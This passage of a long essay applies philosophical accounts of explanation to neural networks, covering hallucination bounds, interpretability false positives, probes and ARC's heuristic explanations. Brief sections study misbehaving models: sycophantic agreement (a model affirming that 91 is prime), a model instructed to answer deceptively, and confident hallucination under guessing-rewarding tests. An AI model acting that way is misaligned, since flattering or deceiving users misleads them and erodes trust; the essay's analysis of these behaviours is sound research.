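Chance enters training through the starting weights and the order of the data. Developers usually draw the weights from a distribution written in the code, so there is a definite probability that training will produce a network that relies on ink. If that probability is .3, it could explain why about 30 of 100 retrained classifiers rely on ink, whatever the developers know about them. It doesn't explain what any of those classifiers does with a photograph.

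It is less clear whether this explains why the clinic's own classifier relies on ink. The developers normally choose a number, called a seed, from which a program generates all the random draws. If they chose 42, that settled the result (apart from rounding), and .3 is only a fact about other seeds. If the seed came from physical noise, there may have been a real chance of .3 until the computer read the noise, and a probability of 0 or 1 afterwards. This is Hanna's problem again, because the facts fix the probability at each moment, but someone who asks "why did we end up with this network?" hasn't specified which moment they mean.

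Suppose a language model gives "benign" a probability of .7 and "malignant" .3. To sample a word, the software draws a number between 0 and 1, and prints "benign" if the number is below .7 and "malignant" otherwise. The generator returns .81, so the software prints "malignant". If the generator is seeded, this process is deterministic and Railton's model doesn't apply. The explanation of this word is then a deduction with .81 as one of its premises.

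Yet the .3, unlike the clinic's 90%, helps produce the outcome, because the computer stores it and uses it to decide which numbers lead to which word. Railton's objection to explaining things by probabilities that have no role in bringing them about therefore doesn't apply. The value of the .3 also doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge or choice of reference class. If we replace the seeded generator with a device that measures quantum noise, the word gets a proper D-N-P explanation: the weights and the text so far gave "malignant" a probability of .3, and it came up.

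Little of the variation in hardware is due to chance. If other users' requests changed an answer, we could deduce the change from a complete log. Chance does play a part when stray particles flip bits in memory, since some of these are alpha particles from the radioactive decay of traces of uranium and thorium in the chips' packaging.

Railton accepts that almost every explanation of a particular event is then probabilistic. Even when we open a switch and a lamp goes out, there was a tiny probability that enough nearby atoms would decay at the right moment to keep it glowing. So deducing the score of 0.93 from the weights is, strictly speaking, a D-N-P explanation with a probability just short of 1. This probability is of a different sort from the nurse's and far less useful, since it doesn't distinguish one photograph from another.

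### Deducing how often a model will be wrong

A network's error rates can have statistical explanations even if its single outputs seldom do. Hempel's deductive-statistical explanations derive one statistical law from others. Salmon illustrates them with a question from the Chevalier de Méré, a seventeenth-century French gambler: why is a player who throws two dice 24 times more likely than not to get no double six? The probability of not getting one on a single throw is 35/36, and the throws are independent, so the probability of getting none in 24 throws is (35/36)²⁴, or about .51.

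Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain in this way why language models state falsehoods with confidence. They consider a base model, which has learned to imitate a large body of text but has had no further training. They divide its possible outputs into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Then they relate producing text to an easier task, which is telling valid outputs from errors. The test for this task draws half its examples from the training distribution and half uniformly from *E*. The bound is:

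```
error rate  ≥  2 × misclassification rate  −  |V|/|E|  −  δ
```

|*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid outputs and errors. To classify an output, we call it valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces outputs above this threshold and how often they occur in the training distribution. If the misclassification rate is 15%, there are 100 errors for every valid output and δ is .02, the model must produce errors at least 27% of the time.

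The classifier can wrongly accept an error or wrongly reject a valid output. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the share of *E* that the classifier accepts is at most the total probability the model gives to those errors. For rejected outputs, the model's total probability is within δ of the training distribution's. Valid outputs account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's total, since there are at most |*V*| of them and each has probability at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound, and the factor of 2 arises because each half of the test counts for half of the misclassification rate.

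The bound explains most about facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues model these by drawing each person's birthday at random. If someone's birthday isn't in the training data, nothing else in the data reveals it. They estimate how often this happens using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, we should expect the base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts δ and some small terms that shrink as the training data and the number of possible wrong answers grow, and it holds with a probability of at least .99.

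The bound depends heavily on the assumption that δ is small. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its δ is large because that answer is rare in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training keeps δ small, since otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its fit to the text. Later training can change δ, so the bound doesn't show that finished products must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues blame hallucinations in finished products on tests that reward guessing by giving no credit for admitting ignorance.

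Hempel's ambiguity can't arise here because the explanation is a deduction. Learning more about the model may give us a better bound, but it can't invalidate the explanation based on the first one.

The ambiguity returns if we use the birthday theorem to explain one particular model's errors. We can deduce that at least 99% of the probability lies on cases where the bound holds, but we need an I-S argument to conclude that it holds for this model. The model might belong to a narrower class in which the bound usually fails. The general inequality doesn't have this weakness, because it holds for every model whose figures we put into it.

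Treating birthdays as random does not make the explanation depend on the explainer's ignorance. People's birthdays are fixed facts, and the random draw represents the absence of any pattern in them that the training procedure could use, so someone who knew every birthday in the world could give the same explanation.

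## Explaining a network by generalising from its observed behaviour

Most people who explain what a network does have never seen its weights. They have watched it work, and they explain a new output by what the network has done before. This reasoning is inductive in the sense that it generalises from observed cases. A nurse reasons this way when concluding from last month's photographs that the classifier flags 90% of photographs with rulers. The word "inductive" has two other uses. In Hempel's inductive-statistical explanations, it describes the link between a conclusion and the premises that make it probable. Hempel's model uses the nurse's claim as a premise, regardless of how the nurse arrived at it. Some people also call an estimate inductive if they would revise it on learning more, even if they worked it out from the weights and never observed an output.

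### "Because it usually does"

Suppose someone asks why the lesion classifier flagged a photograph with a ruler, and the nurse answers that it nearly always flags such photographs. This suggests that the flag wasn't a fluke caused by something like a corrupted file. But the earlier flags did not help cause this one, since the classifier would have given the same score if the clinic had never used it before. The weights are a common cause of the old flags and the new one, just as a drop in air pressure causes both the barometer reading and the storm in Salmon's example.

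Language models are a partial exception, because the software feeds the earlier part of a conversation back into the network. If a model has answered five questions in rhyme, it may answer the sixth in rhyme because the first five answers are part of its input. In that case, the earlier answers explain the new one by causing it.

### "Because it is sycophantic"

People also explain a chatbot's answers by its traits. Suppose a user writes "I think 91 is prime. Am I right?" and the model says yes, although 91 is 7 × 13. Someone might explain this answer by saying that the model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with whatever the user believes.

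Molière made fun of doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to put people to sleep. If "sycophantic" only means "often agrees with users", then saying that a model often agrees with users because it is sycophantic likewise renames the regularity instead of explaining it.

The trait does better as an explanation of the single answer about 91. It implies that the model said yes because of the user's opinion, and that it would have called 91 composite for a user who thought so. That could be false, because the model may just be unable to factorise 91. We can check by asking again without giving an opinion. If it still calls 91 prime, sycophancy probably doesn't explain the answer, however sycophantic the model is in general.

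A trait also explains more if it connects different kinds of behaviour. If a model praises bad poems and also abandons correct answers when users object, we may suspect that both have one cause, such as training on ratings from people who like agreement. Similarly, when we say a glass broke because it was fragile, we take "fragile" to stand for something about the glass, even if we can't say what. Whether "sycophantic" stands for any one thing in a network is an empirical question that more examples of agreement won't settle.

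### A trait that predicts for the wrong reason

Imagine that researchers give a model 100 opinions, each followed by "Am I right?", and it agrees with 90 of them. They conclude that it is sycophantic, and correctly predict that it will agree with about 90 of the next 100. Then someone changes the last word of the question:

| Question | Times the model says yes | Times it agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
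| "Am I right?" | 90 | 90 |
| "Am I wrong?" | 90 | 10 |

The model answers yes to most questions, whatever their content. This tendency produced both the agreement in the first test and the agreement the researchers then predicted. The sycophancy hypothesis predicted the answers without explaining any of them, and no number of further answers would have exposed the mistake as long as everyone asked "Am I right?"

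*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes a real classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background. The explanation "it recognises wolves" would have predicted its answers well until the classifier was given a photo of a husky in the snow.

The same thing can happen inside a network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider activations that accurately predict whether a language model will refuse a request. These activations might cause the refusal, or an earlier layer might represent some other concept that affects both. We can't tell which by observation alone, but we can by changing the activations and watching the result.

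### Whether a good record is enough

A regularity in a network's past behaviour helps to explain a new output only if it extends to the new case. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a track record alone, which he calls "brute inductive considerations", can't justify scientists' belief that a deep learning model is reliable. The record of deep learning in general doesn't help, because nobody has counted the failed models. A particular model's results on new test data are better evidence, but models that pass the same tests can still behave differently in use. Real data are also often fat-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are much more common than in a bell curve, so even a large test set may miss many kinds of extreme case. Since nobody can read a model's general rules from its weights, scientists can rarely say in advance where it will fail.

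Testing a classifier on a random sample can give good evidence that its error rate is low, even if the distribution has fat tails. Suppose it makes no mistakes on a random sample of 3,000 photographs from one clinic. If it misclassified 1 in 1,000 of the clinic's photographs, it would pass such a test only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so we can be fairly confident that its error rate there is lower than that. Fat tails matter more when some mistakes are far worse than others. Duede's argument is also much stronger for a second clinic with a different camera, which the calculation doesn't cover.

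Duede doesn't require people to understand everything they rely on. Scientists long used mercury thermometers because of observed correlations, and Galileo improved his telescopes without an adequate theory of refraction. But in those cases a stable physical process connected the instrument with the world and kept working under the right conditions. A deep learning model's answers depend on a function it has learned, and its users don't know when that function works. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but thinks the justification must come partly from elsewhere, perhaps from new techniques for studying the models.

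*Of opaque oracles* takes a more favourable view of testing, in reply to a different critic, Inkeri Koskinen. It argues that scientists may rely on an opaque network if trustworthy researchers have compellingly established by empirical means that it is reliable in the relevant context. One example it gives is AlphaFold2, whose developers entered it in a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had not yet published. AlphaFold2's results there are still a track record, but the contest was a much more demanding test than a series of familiar cases.

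Durán also defends relying on a program without looking inside it, but not on its track record alone. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), he describes reliability as a propensity to give correct outputs. The evidence for it includes how people built and maintained the program, whether its concepts have a scientific basis, and how other researchers have tested it. He warns about a network that two computer scientists trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It was about 95% accurate, and its accuracy fell to 48% when they retrained it with random labels, so it had apparently found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán denies that this justifies believing anyone is a criminal, because no theory of crime connects criminality with the shape of a person's mouth.

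Durán and Duede agree that a bare record isn't enough, but they differ over whether the rest of the justification has to come from understanding the model. Another of Durán's cases suggests that being able to read a program doesn't by itself prevent failures. Guidance software that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket destroyed the first Ariane 5 about 37 seconds after launch, because the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the 16 bits that the program used to store it. The engineers could have read every line of the program, but they hadn't checked it for the new rocket's flight path.

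A network's track record may not explain its outputs, even if it justifies relying on the network. The British navy learned from experience that lemons cured scurvy, but that experience didn't explain how they cured it.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places and, to show why correction matters, had not corrected for the number of tests. If 1,000 places contain only noise and the test has a 5% false-positive rate, about 50 of them will look significant.

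Méloux and colleagues argue that explanations of networks are statistical estimates too, and can be false positives. They use "dead salmon" for any case in which a method finds an explanation in a network that contains no relevant mechanism. Networks with random weights are a convenient test, and Méloux and colleagues collect results for most of the popular methods:

| Method | What it looks for | What researchers found with random networks |
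|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The parts of an input that mattered most | Heat maps can still look plausible |
| Probing | A property that a simple classifier, called a probe, can read from the activations | Probes can be highly accurate |
| Sparse autoencoders | A few features, from a long learned list, that add up to the activations | Many features seem to have a meaning |
| Circuit discovery | A small part of the network that produces a behaviour | Small networks yield many incompatible circuits |
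| Causal abstraction | A match between parts of the network and the steps of an algorithm | Existing methods can find a match |

They propose running the same method on the trained network and on many copies with random weights, and then calculating:

```
p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well)
    / (1 + number of random networks)
```

If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 8/101, or about .08, which is above the usual threshold of .05. Twenty random networks can be enough to get below that threshold, since the lowest possible *p* is then 1/21, or about .048.

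Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model from Google, using probes that predicted from its activations whether a film review was positive. They trained the probes on 1,000 sentences and compared BERT with 100 random versions of the model. The probes did far better than chance at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random versions at any layer. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, they did significantly better than those on the random versions only at the middle layers.

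Random networks do so well because they don't destroy the information in their input. A review that contains "dreadful" still produces different activations from one that contains "delightful", and a probe can learn the difference. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues measured how much of this information was present from the start. They used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia, a small language model. The vectors that represent the words, before any processing by the layers, accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After passing through randomised layers, they still accounted for about 38%. The trained layers improved the prediction slightly, and by the end the trained model predicted locations clearly better than the random ones.

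The test is a sensible minimum. A probe that fails it gives no good evidence of what training added, but the failure doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment. If the probe passes, we know that training changed the activations, though the network might still not use the information the probe detects.

### Patterns that a network doesn't use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the mechanisms inside networks, notes that later layers may never use a property that a probe can read from earlier ones. Even if they do use it, the probe may not reliably show where. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe that works throughout layers 0 to 15 of Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text. Changing the activations along the probe's direction has the largest effect at layer 5, but the probe's accuracy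 does not distinguish that layer from the others.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B, another Google language model. They told the model to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They ranked the features twice, once by how much the probe depends on them and once by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists.

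Removing 16 of the shared features changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed it on about 6%, and removing random sets changed it on 1%. The probe-only features shifted the probe's reading more than the shared ones did, so someone watching the probe would have thought them more important. The contrast was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, with 12% for shared features and 9% for probe-only ones. The probe-only features therefore seem to have a small effect on the model's answer.

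A pattern can also be real and still not come from the process that people credit with it. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, examined models that reason in lists of numbers, called latent thoughts, instead of words. One of them, Coconut, feeds each thought back into the network to produce the next. Earlier researchers had found signs in these thoughts that Coconut solves puzzles about chains of links by exploring several routes at once. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model in the same way, but gave it fixed learned markers in place of the feedback, and it showed the same signs. They also measured accuracy with and without the thoughts:

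| Model | Link puzzles, with and without thoughts | Arithmetic, with and without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
| CODI, another latent reasoning model | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4%, 95.6% | 26.4%, 21.4% |

Coconut depends heavily on its thoughts for arithmetic but barely needs them for the puzzles, where researchers had interpreted them as a search. It might still have used the thoughts for the puzzles when they were available, and solved the puzzles another way only when they were removed. To check this, Aswal and colleagues copied the thoughts from one puzzle into a run on another. The copied thoughts did not make Coconut any more likely to give the first puzzle's answer.

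### What belongs to the explainer

Two hospitals that test the same classifier on different photographs have different evidence, so they may disagree about how often it flags photographs containing rulers. But once they agree on which population of photographs they mean, they are estimating the same rate, and larger random samples from that population will tend to bring their estimates closer together.

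The strength of the evidence can depend on what else the explainer tried. Suppose two researchers report the same correlation between one neuron and the sentiment of the same reviews. One tested only that neuron, so she has some evidence. The other has very little, because he tested 1,000 neurons and reported the one with the strongest correlation. It would be odd to conclude that the neuron explains the network's behaviour for only one of them.

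Méloux and colleagues hold that no single explanation of a network is correct, because researchers choose what to ask, what form the answer may take and how to measure its errors. Once those choices are made, finding the best explanation is an "objective inference problem", though several explanations may tie. Depending on these choices is similar to depending on which question someone asks, which is harmless. The researchers who only asked "Am I right?" had good evidence that their model was sycophantic, but they were wrong about why it agreed, and would have been wrong even if nobody had thought to ask "Am I wrong?"

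## Heuristic explanations: estimates that hold until more structure is found

Hempel assumed that *K* contains all its own logical consequences, which philosophers call "logical omniscience". If that were so, an engineer who had only read the lesion classifier's weights would know its score for every possible photograph.

Real engineers know the facts about the classifier but haven't derived its behaviour from them. They only need to calculate, whereas a doctor who can't say which patients will develop paresis has to observe something new. Standard probability theory can't represent the engineers' kind of ignorance, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, so under the theory anyone who gives this a probability of 1/10 is making a mistake, even if they have had no time to work it out.

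Limiting *K* to what the engineer has worked out so far would make explanations depend on missing calculations instead of missing observations, and Coffa's objection applies to both. It may be better for the definition itself to limit calculation, without referring to what anyone believes.

### Observers with limited computing power

In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues defined "usable information", which counts only the information that a given family of predictive models can use. An encrypted message may determine the original text completely, yet contain almost no usable information about it for models that can't break the code.

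Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the running time instead. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit *T*, and choose the one with the lowest value of:

```
length of the program in bits  +  expected surprise of the data in bits
```

If the program assigns probability *p* to an outcome, the surprise of that outcome is log₂(1/*p*) bits. The length of the chosen program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that an observer with this much time can extract. The expected surprise measures how much still looks random to that observer.

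Suppose a pseudo-random generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so for them the output contains at most 256 bits of randomness, but to an observer with a realistic amount of time it looks like a million random bits. Finzi and colleagues prove more generally that the output of a cryptographically secure generator has nearly maximal randomness and almost no structure for any observer whose running time grows only as a power of the seed's length.

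A time limit can also increase how much structure there is to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules, and small patterns called gliders emerge and travel across the grid. Someone who can simulate the whole grid needs only the rules, but someone who can't simulate that far ahead will predict better by learning how gliders move, even though the rules already determine this.

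Finzi and colleagues call information "observer dependent", but the only relevant property of the observer here is computing power. Two people with the same time limit get the same values whatever they believe, apart from a small difference if they use different programming languages.

### Assuming there is no pattern until someone finds one

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants explanations of networks that tolerate some uncertainty. Compact proofs lose precision because they must allow for the worst case in every interaction that hasn't been analysed. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes making the best guess from whatever structure someone has pointed out, and assuming by default that there is no other structure. ARC calls such an estimate a heuristic explanation. For example, if we treat the digits of π as random, we should expect a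 tenth of them to be 0.

The main default is the "presumption of independence", which treats quantities as unrelated until an argument relates them. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) points out that we would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to measure this probability directly, but only about 3 million to measure the three conditions separately. If someone then shows that the second condition holds whenever the first does, the estimate rises to 10⁻¹², a kind of revision that a valid proof never needs.

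Number theorists also reason this way. Let λ(*i*) be +1 if *i* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If we treat these values as unrelated coin tosses, their average over the numbers up to 2³⁰ should be close to 0. When ARC used this example in June 2026, nobody had proved that the values are unrelated, though ARC noted that this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that the sum of λ over the numbers up to *N* grows hardly faster than √*N*, much as it would for coin tosses.

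ARC imagines a general program for such reasoning, called a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity *Y* and a list of arguments π₁, …, πₘ, and returns an estimate, written *G*(*Y* | π₁, …, πₘ). Like a proof checker, it uses only the arguments it receives. If an argument proves that *Y* lies between two numbers, the estimate must lie between them.

### The digits of twenty square roots

ARC illustrates the estimator with a quantity *Y*, the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Each argument is a calculation of one of these twenty digits. Until the estimator has that calculation, it treats the digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5.

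| Digits calculated so far | Calculation | Estimate of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × 4.5 | 90 |
| √101 | 5 + 19 × 4.5 | 90.5 |
| √101 and √102 | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 | 90 |
| √101 to √110 | 37 + 10 × 4.5 | 82 |
| All twenty | 78 | 78 |

The estimate returns to 90 after two arguments, but 18 digits are now unknown instead of 20. The estimate becomes exact once all 20 digits are known.

An argument can mislead even when its premises are true. The sixth digits of √104, √110, √114 and √116 are 9, 8, 8 and 9, so someone who supplies only these four calculations gets an estimate of 34 + 16 × 4.5 = 106. Someone who supplies only √105, √106, √107 and √118, whose digits are all 0, gets 72. True premises support very different conclusions here, which is a milder form of Hempel's ambiguity. The obvious remedy in this case is to supply all eight calculations, which gives 88. But that works only if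 somebody supplies them, and ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will lead to a stable estimate.

ARC has also looked for general rules that any good estimator should obey. One is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its arguments imply that its estimate is probably too low, the estimate should already be higher. ARC first tried to express this by requiring the estimator's estimate of its own error to always be zero, but found drawbacks in using the estimator to evaluate itself. It then tried requiring the actual errors to average out to zero over many quantities. ARC found obstacles to this even with small, simple sets of arguments, so it rejected that requirement and left the correct formulation open.

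ARC describes an estimate as a best guess "conditional on a state of knowledge", which sounds a lot like Hempel's view. An all-knowing being would have all twenty calculations, so it would know that the sum is 78 and have nothing to estimate. Similarly, no statistical explanation of the classifier's outputs remained once *K* contained every truth.

The resemblance is only partial. On Hempel's account, the ruler stopped explaining the flag when the nurse learned about the flash, but 90.5 remains the right estimate given the digit of √101 alone, no matter what anyone learns later. The estimate follows from the arguments as a conclusion follows from premises, whether or not anyone accepts them or knows of others. So the dependence on arguments is harmless, but we still need a reason to think that an estimate explains anything when it treats fixed digits as random.

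### Counting surprise in bits

ARC scores explanations by a method called surprise accounting:

```
total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation
```

The surprise of the explanation measures how much of it happens to work out for no apparent reason. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we have the explanation. Both are in bits, so we can add them, unlike a proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees. An explanation with a lower total is better.

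ARC's example is a circuit of 15 gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT on a wire reverses its value. The circuit has two halves of 7 gates each, which receive the same 8 inputs, and a final gate that combines their results. The gates look haphazard, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of input values.

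| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output seems equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so getting TRUE counts as 1 bit for each of the 256 inputs. Noticing that the final gate is an OR adds 1 bit, because it could as easily have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times in four, so each output now counts as only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

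The pattern of NOTs appears when we compare each wire in the top half with the matching wire in the bottom half. In the layer nearest the inputs, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT, while in every later layer either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so stating the pattern takes 15 bits. The pattern implies that matching wires tend to carry opposite values, but this tendency halves with each layer, and at the final gate the correlation is only −0.125. The probability of TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.78125, which is barely enough to justify the extra bits.

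The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Specifying it takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "not (*A* and *B*)" is the same as "(not *A*) or (not *B*)", so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the explanation is now a proof that the final OR always outputs TRUE.

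A better explanation could exist. To judge whether to keep looking, ARC compares the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. Whoever built this circuit chose the top half at random, made the bottom half its negation and joined them with an OR. That fixed 23 yes-or-no choices that could have gone differently, so there is no reason to expect a total below 23.

Some behaviour has no short explanation. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, the list itself may have the lowest total surprise, and ARC would accept it as good enough.

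The square roots seem to be such a case. If the twenty digits were random, they would add up to exactly 78 about 2% of the time, a surprise of about 5.6 bits. Calculating the digits removes this surprise, but each digit adds log₂10, or about 3.3 bits, because nothing led us to expect it, for a total of about 66 bits. By this measure, "the digits have no relevant pattern" explains the sum better than the twenty calculations do, even for a being that has done all of them.

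We can read "no relevant pattern" as a claim about the digits, that no argument reduces the surprise by more than the argument itself adds. Such an argument would make the claim false even if nobody ever found it. This is a possible reply to Coffa, who could object that treating the digits as random only expresses our ignorance. The claim resembles Salmon's objective homogeneity, with a penalty for each way of dividing the class. As ARC stresses, it is very hard to prove that something lacks structure, so we will seldom be certain that a heuristic explanation of this kind is correct.

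Counting the surprise of the explanation itself also helps with the copy of the classifier, which predicted every flag without explaining any. Suppose the classifier flags one photograph in eight, so that a flag carries 3 bits of surprise. Once we know that the copy flagged the photograph, the original's flag is no surprise. But the copy's answer was as surprising as the flag, so it adds 3 bits and the total stays the same. Replaying the classifier's arithmetic doesn't reduce the total either, which fits the intuition that a replay establishes the score of 0.93 without showing why it is so high.

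### Someone who knew about the circuit already

An engineer might know, before looking at the circuit, that its manufacturer always makes the bottom half the negation of the top. The patterns of NOTs and gates would then add no surprise. Only the final OR would add any, so the total would be 1 + 0 = 1 bit instead of 23. If the engineer also knew that the manufacturer always finishes with an OR, the total would be 0.

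So the same explanation of the same circuit gets different scores from people who know different things, as Hempel would have expected. But we can describe the difference without mentioning either person. The total of 23 comes from comparing this circuit with every circuit of the same shape, as if someone had tossed a coin for each gate and each NOT. The total of 1 comes from comparing it only with circuits whose bottom half negates the top. Either person can do both calculations, but neither can show which class gives the real score.

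Even small changes to the class can affect the total. If the final gate could equally well have been an AND, an OR, or either of these followed by a NOT, then noticing the OR would take 2 bits, and the best total would be 24. Jacob Hilton, the ARC researcher behind the example, has acknowledged that considering only AND and OR gates was somewhat arbitrary. He described this as one obstacle to making heuristic explanations precise, and said that the core issue remained unresolved. Choosing which circuits to consider is an instance of the old reference class problem.

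The same choice affects how we judge the square roots. The twenty calculations count as 66 bits only if we compare the digits with random ones. If the class includes everything an all-knowing being knows, every digit counts as zero bits, and so does the sum.

### Understanding a network with 32 parameters

ARC now treats explaining a whole network as estimating its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. ARC's *AlgZoo* calls for a "mechanistic" estimate, which means one reached by reasoning from the network's structure instead of generalising from a sample of its outputs.

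ARC gives an extreme example of the difference. Suppose a function takes *n* bits as input, and a rough argument gives an estimated average output of 0. We then try 100 inputs and get 1 every time. The sampling estimate of the average is now about 1. A mechanistic estimator has to give 100/2ⁿ (about 0.1 for 10-bit inputs), because it has counted those 100 inputs and has no argument that connects them with the rest. ARC believes that if the function does always output 1, there is a short explanation of why. The samples are evidence that there is a reason for the average but don't reveal what it is, and the estimator may give 1 only once it has the explanation.

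AlgZoo is a collection of small networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that ARC trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 1 error in 13,000 | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | "More-or-less" fully |
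| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network's answer depends on the sign of *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the numbers and the coefficients *a*₀ and *a*₁ take different values in six regions of the plane. In four of the regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹. From this difference, ARC calculated an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to give such a precise estimate.

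The explanation uses 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the first four regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. Almost no surprise is left. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of selection that training applied to it, and thinks 40 is a plausible figure for this model. Checking region by region doesn't work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the explanation would soon need more bits than the weights contain.

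ARC also found that one neuron in the 432-parameter network approximately records the largest number so far, and that others record the largest number with one item left out, which helps to find the second-largest. ARC built a larger network by hand that works this way and is right 99% of the time. ARC isn't satisfied with this explanation, though many researchers would be. It has closely analysed only 5 of the trained network's 16 neurons, and its account doesn't yield an adequate estimate of that network's 95.3% accuracy.

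This standard is demanding, but it has an advantage over asking whether an explanation seems illuminating. Trying to calculate the network's accuracy from an explanation shows how much the explanation leaves out. A description of what the neurons do may be correct and still omit most of what determines that accuracy.

### Beating random sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling is hard to beat even for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary layered networks with random weights, whose inputs follow a bell curve. Its method estimates the average output of each particular network without running it.

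Suppose a neuron's weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the neuron turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, its average activation is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. If a neuron in the next layer gives two such activations weights of 2 and −1, its average sum is about 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4. To find how widely that sum varies, we also need to know how the two activations vary together. The sum no longer follows an exact bell curve, so the errors grow if we keep assuming that it does.

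Wu and colleagues therefore carry more information from layer to layer. They track numbers called cumulants, which include the means, the covariances (how pairs of activations vary together) and, for greater accuracy, higher-order cumulants that describe relationships among three or more activations. The method mostly ignores cumulants above a chosen order. This applies the presumption of independence again, by treating larger groups of neurons as unrelated except through the relationships already included.

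For a network *n* neurons wide and a typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², while the new method takes time proportional to *n*/ε². The proof applies to a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small errors. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method did better than sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

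The method does especially well on rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that it sometimes came within 30% of the true probability of events 100 times rarer than 1 in *N*, using about as much arithmetic as *N* samples would take. Those *N* samples would probably not include even one such event. However, the method's programs often took longer to run than sampling did, because nobody had tuned them for the hardware.

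The larger limitation is that the method relies on random weights, which keep the distributions of activations close to bell curves. Training can make particular relationships among many neurons important, and the estimator would then need advice about which relationships to track.

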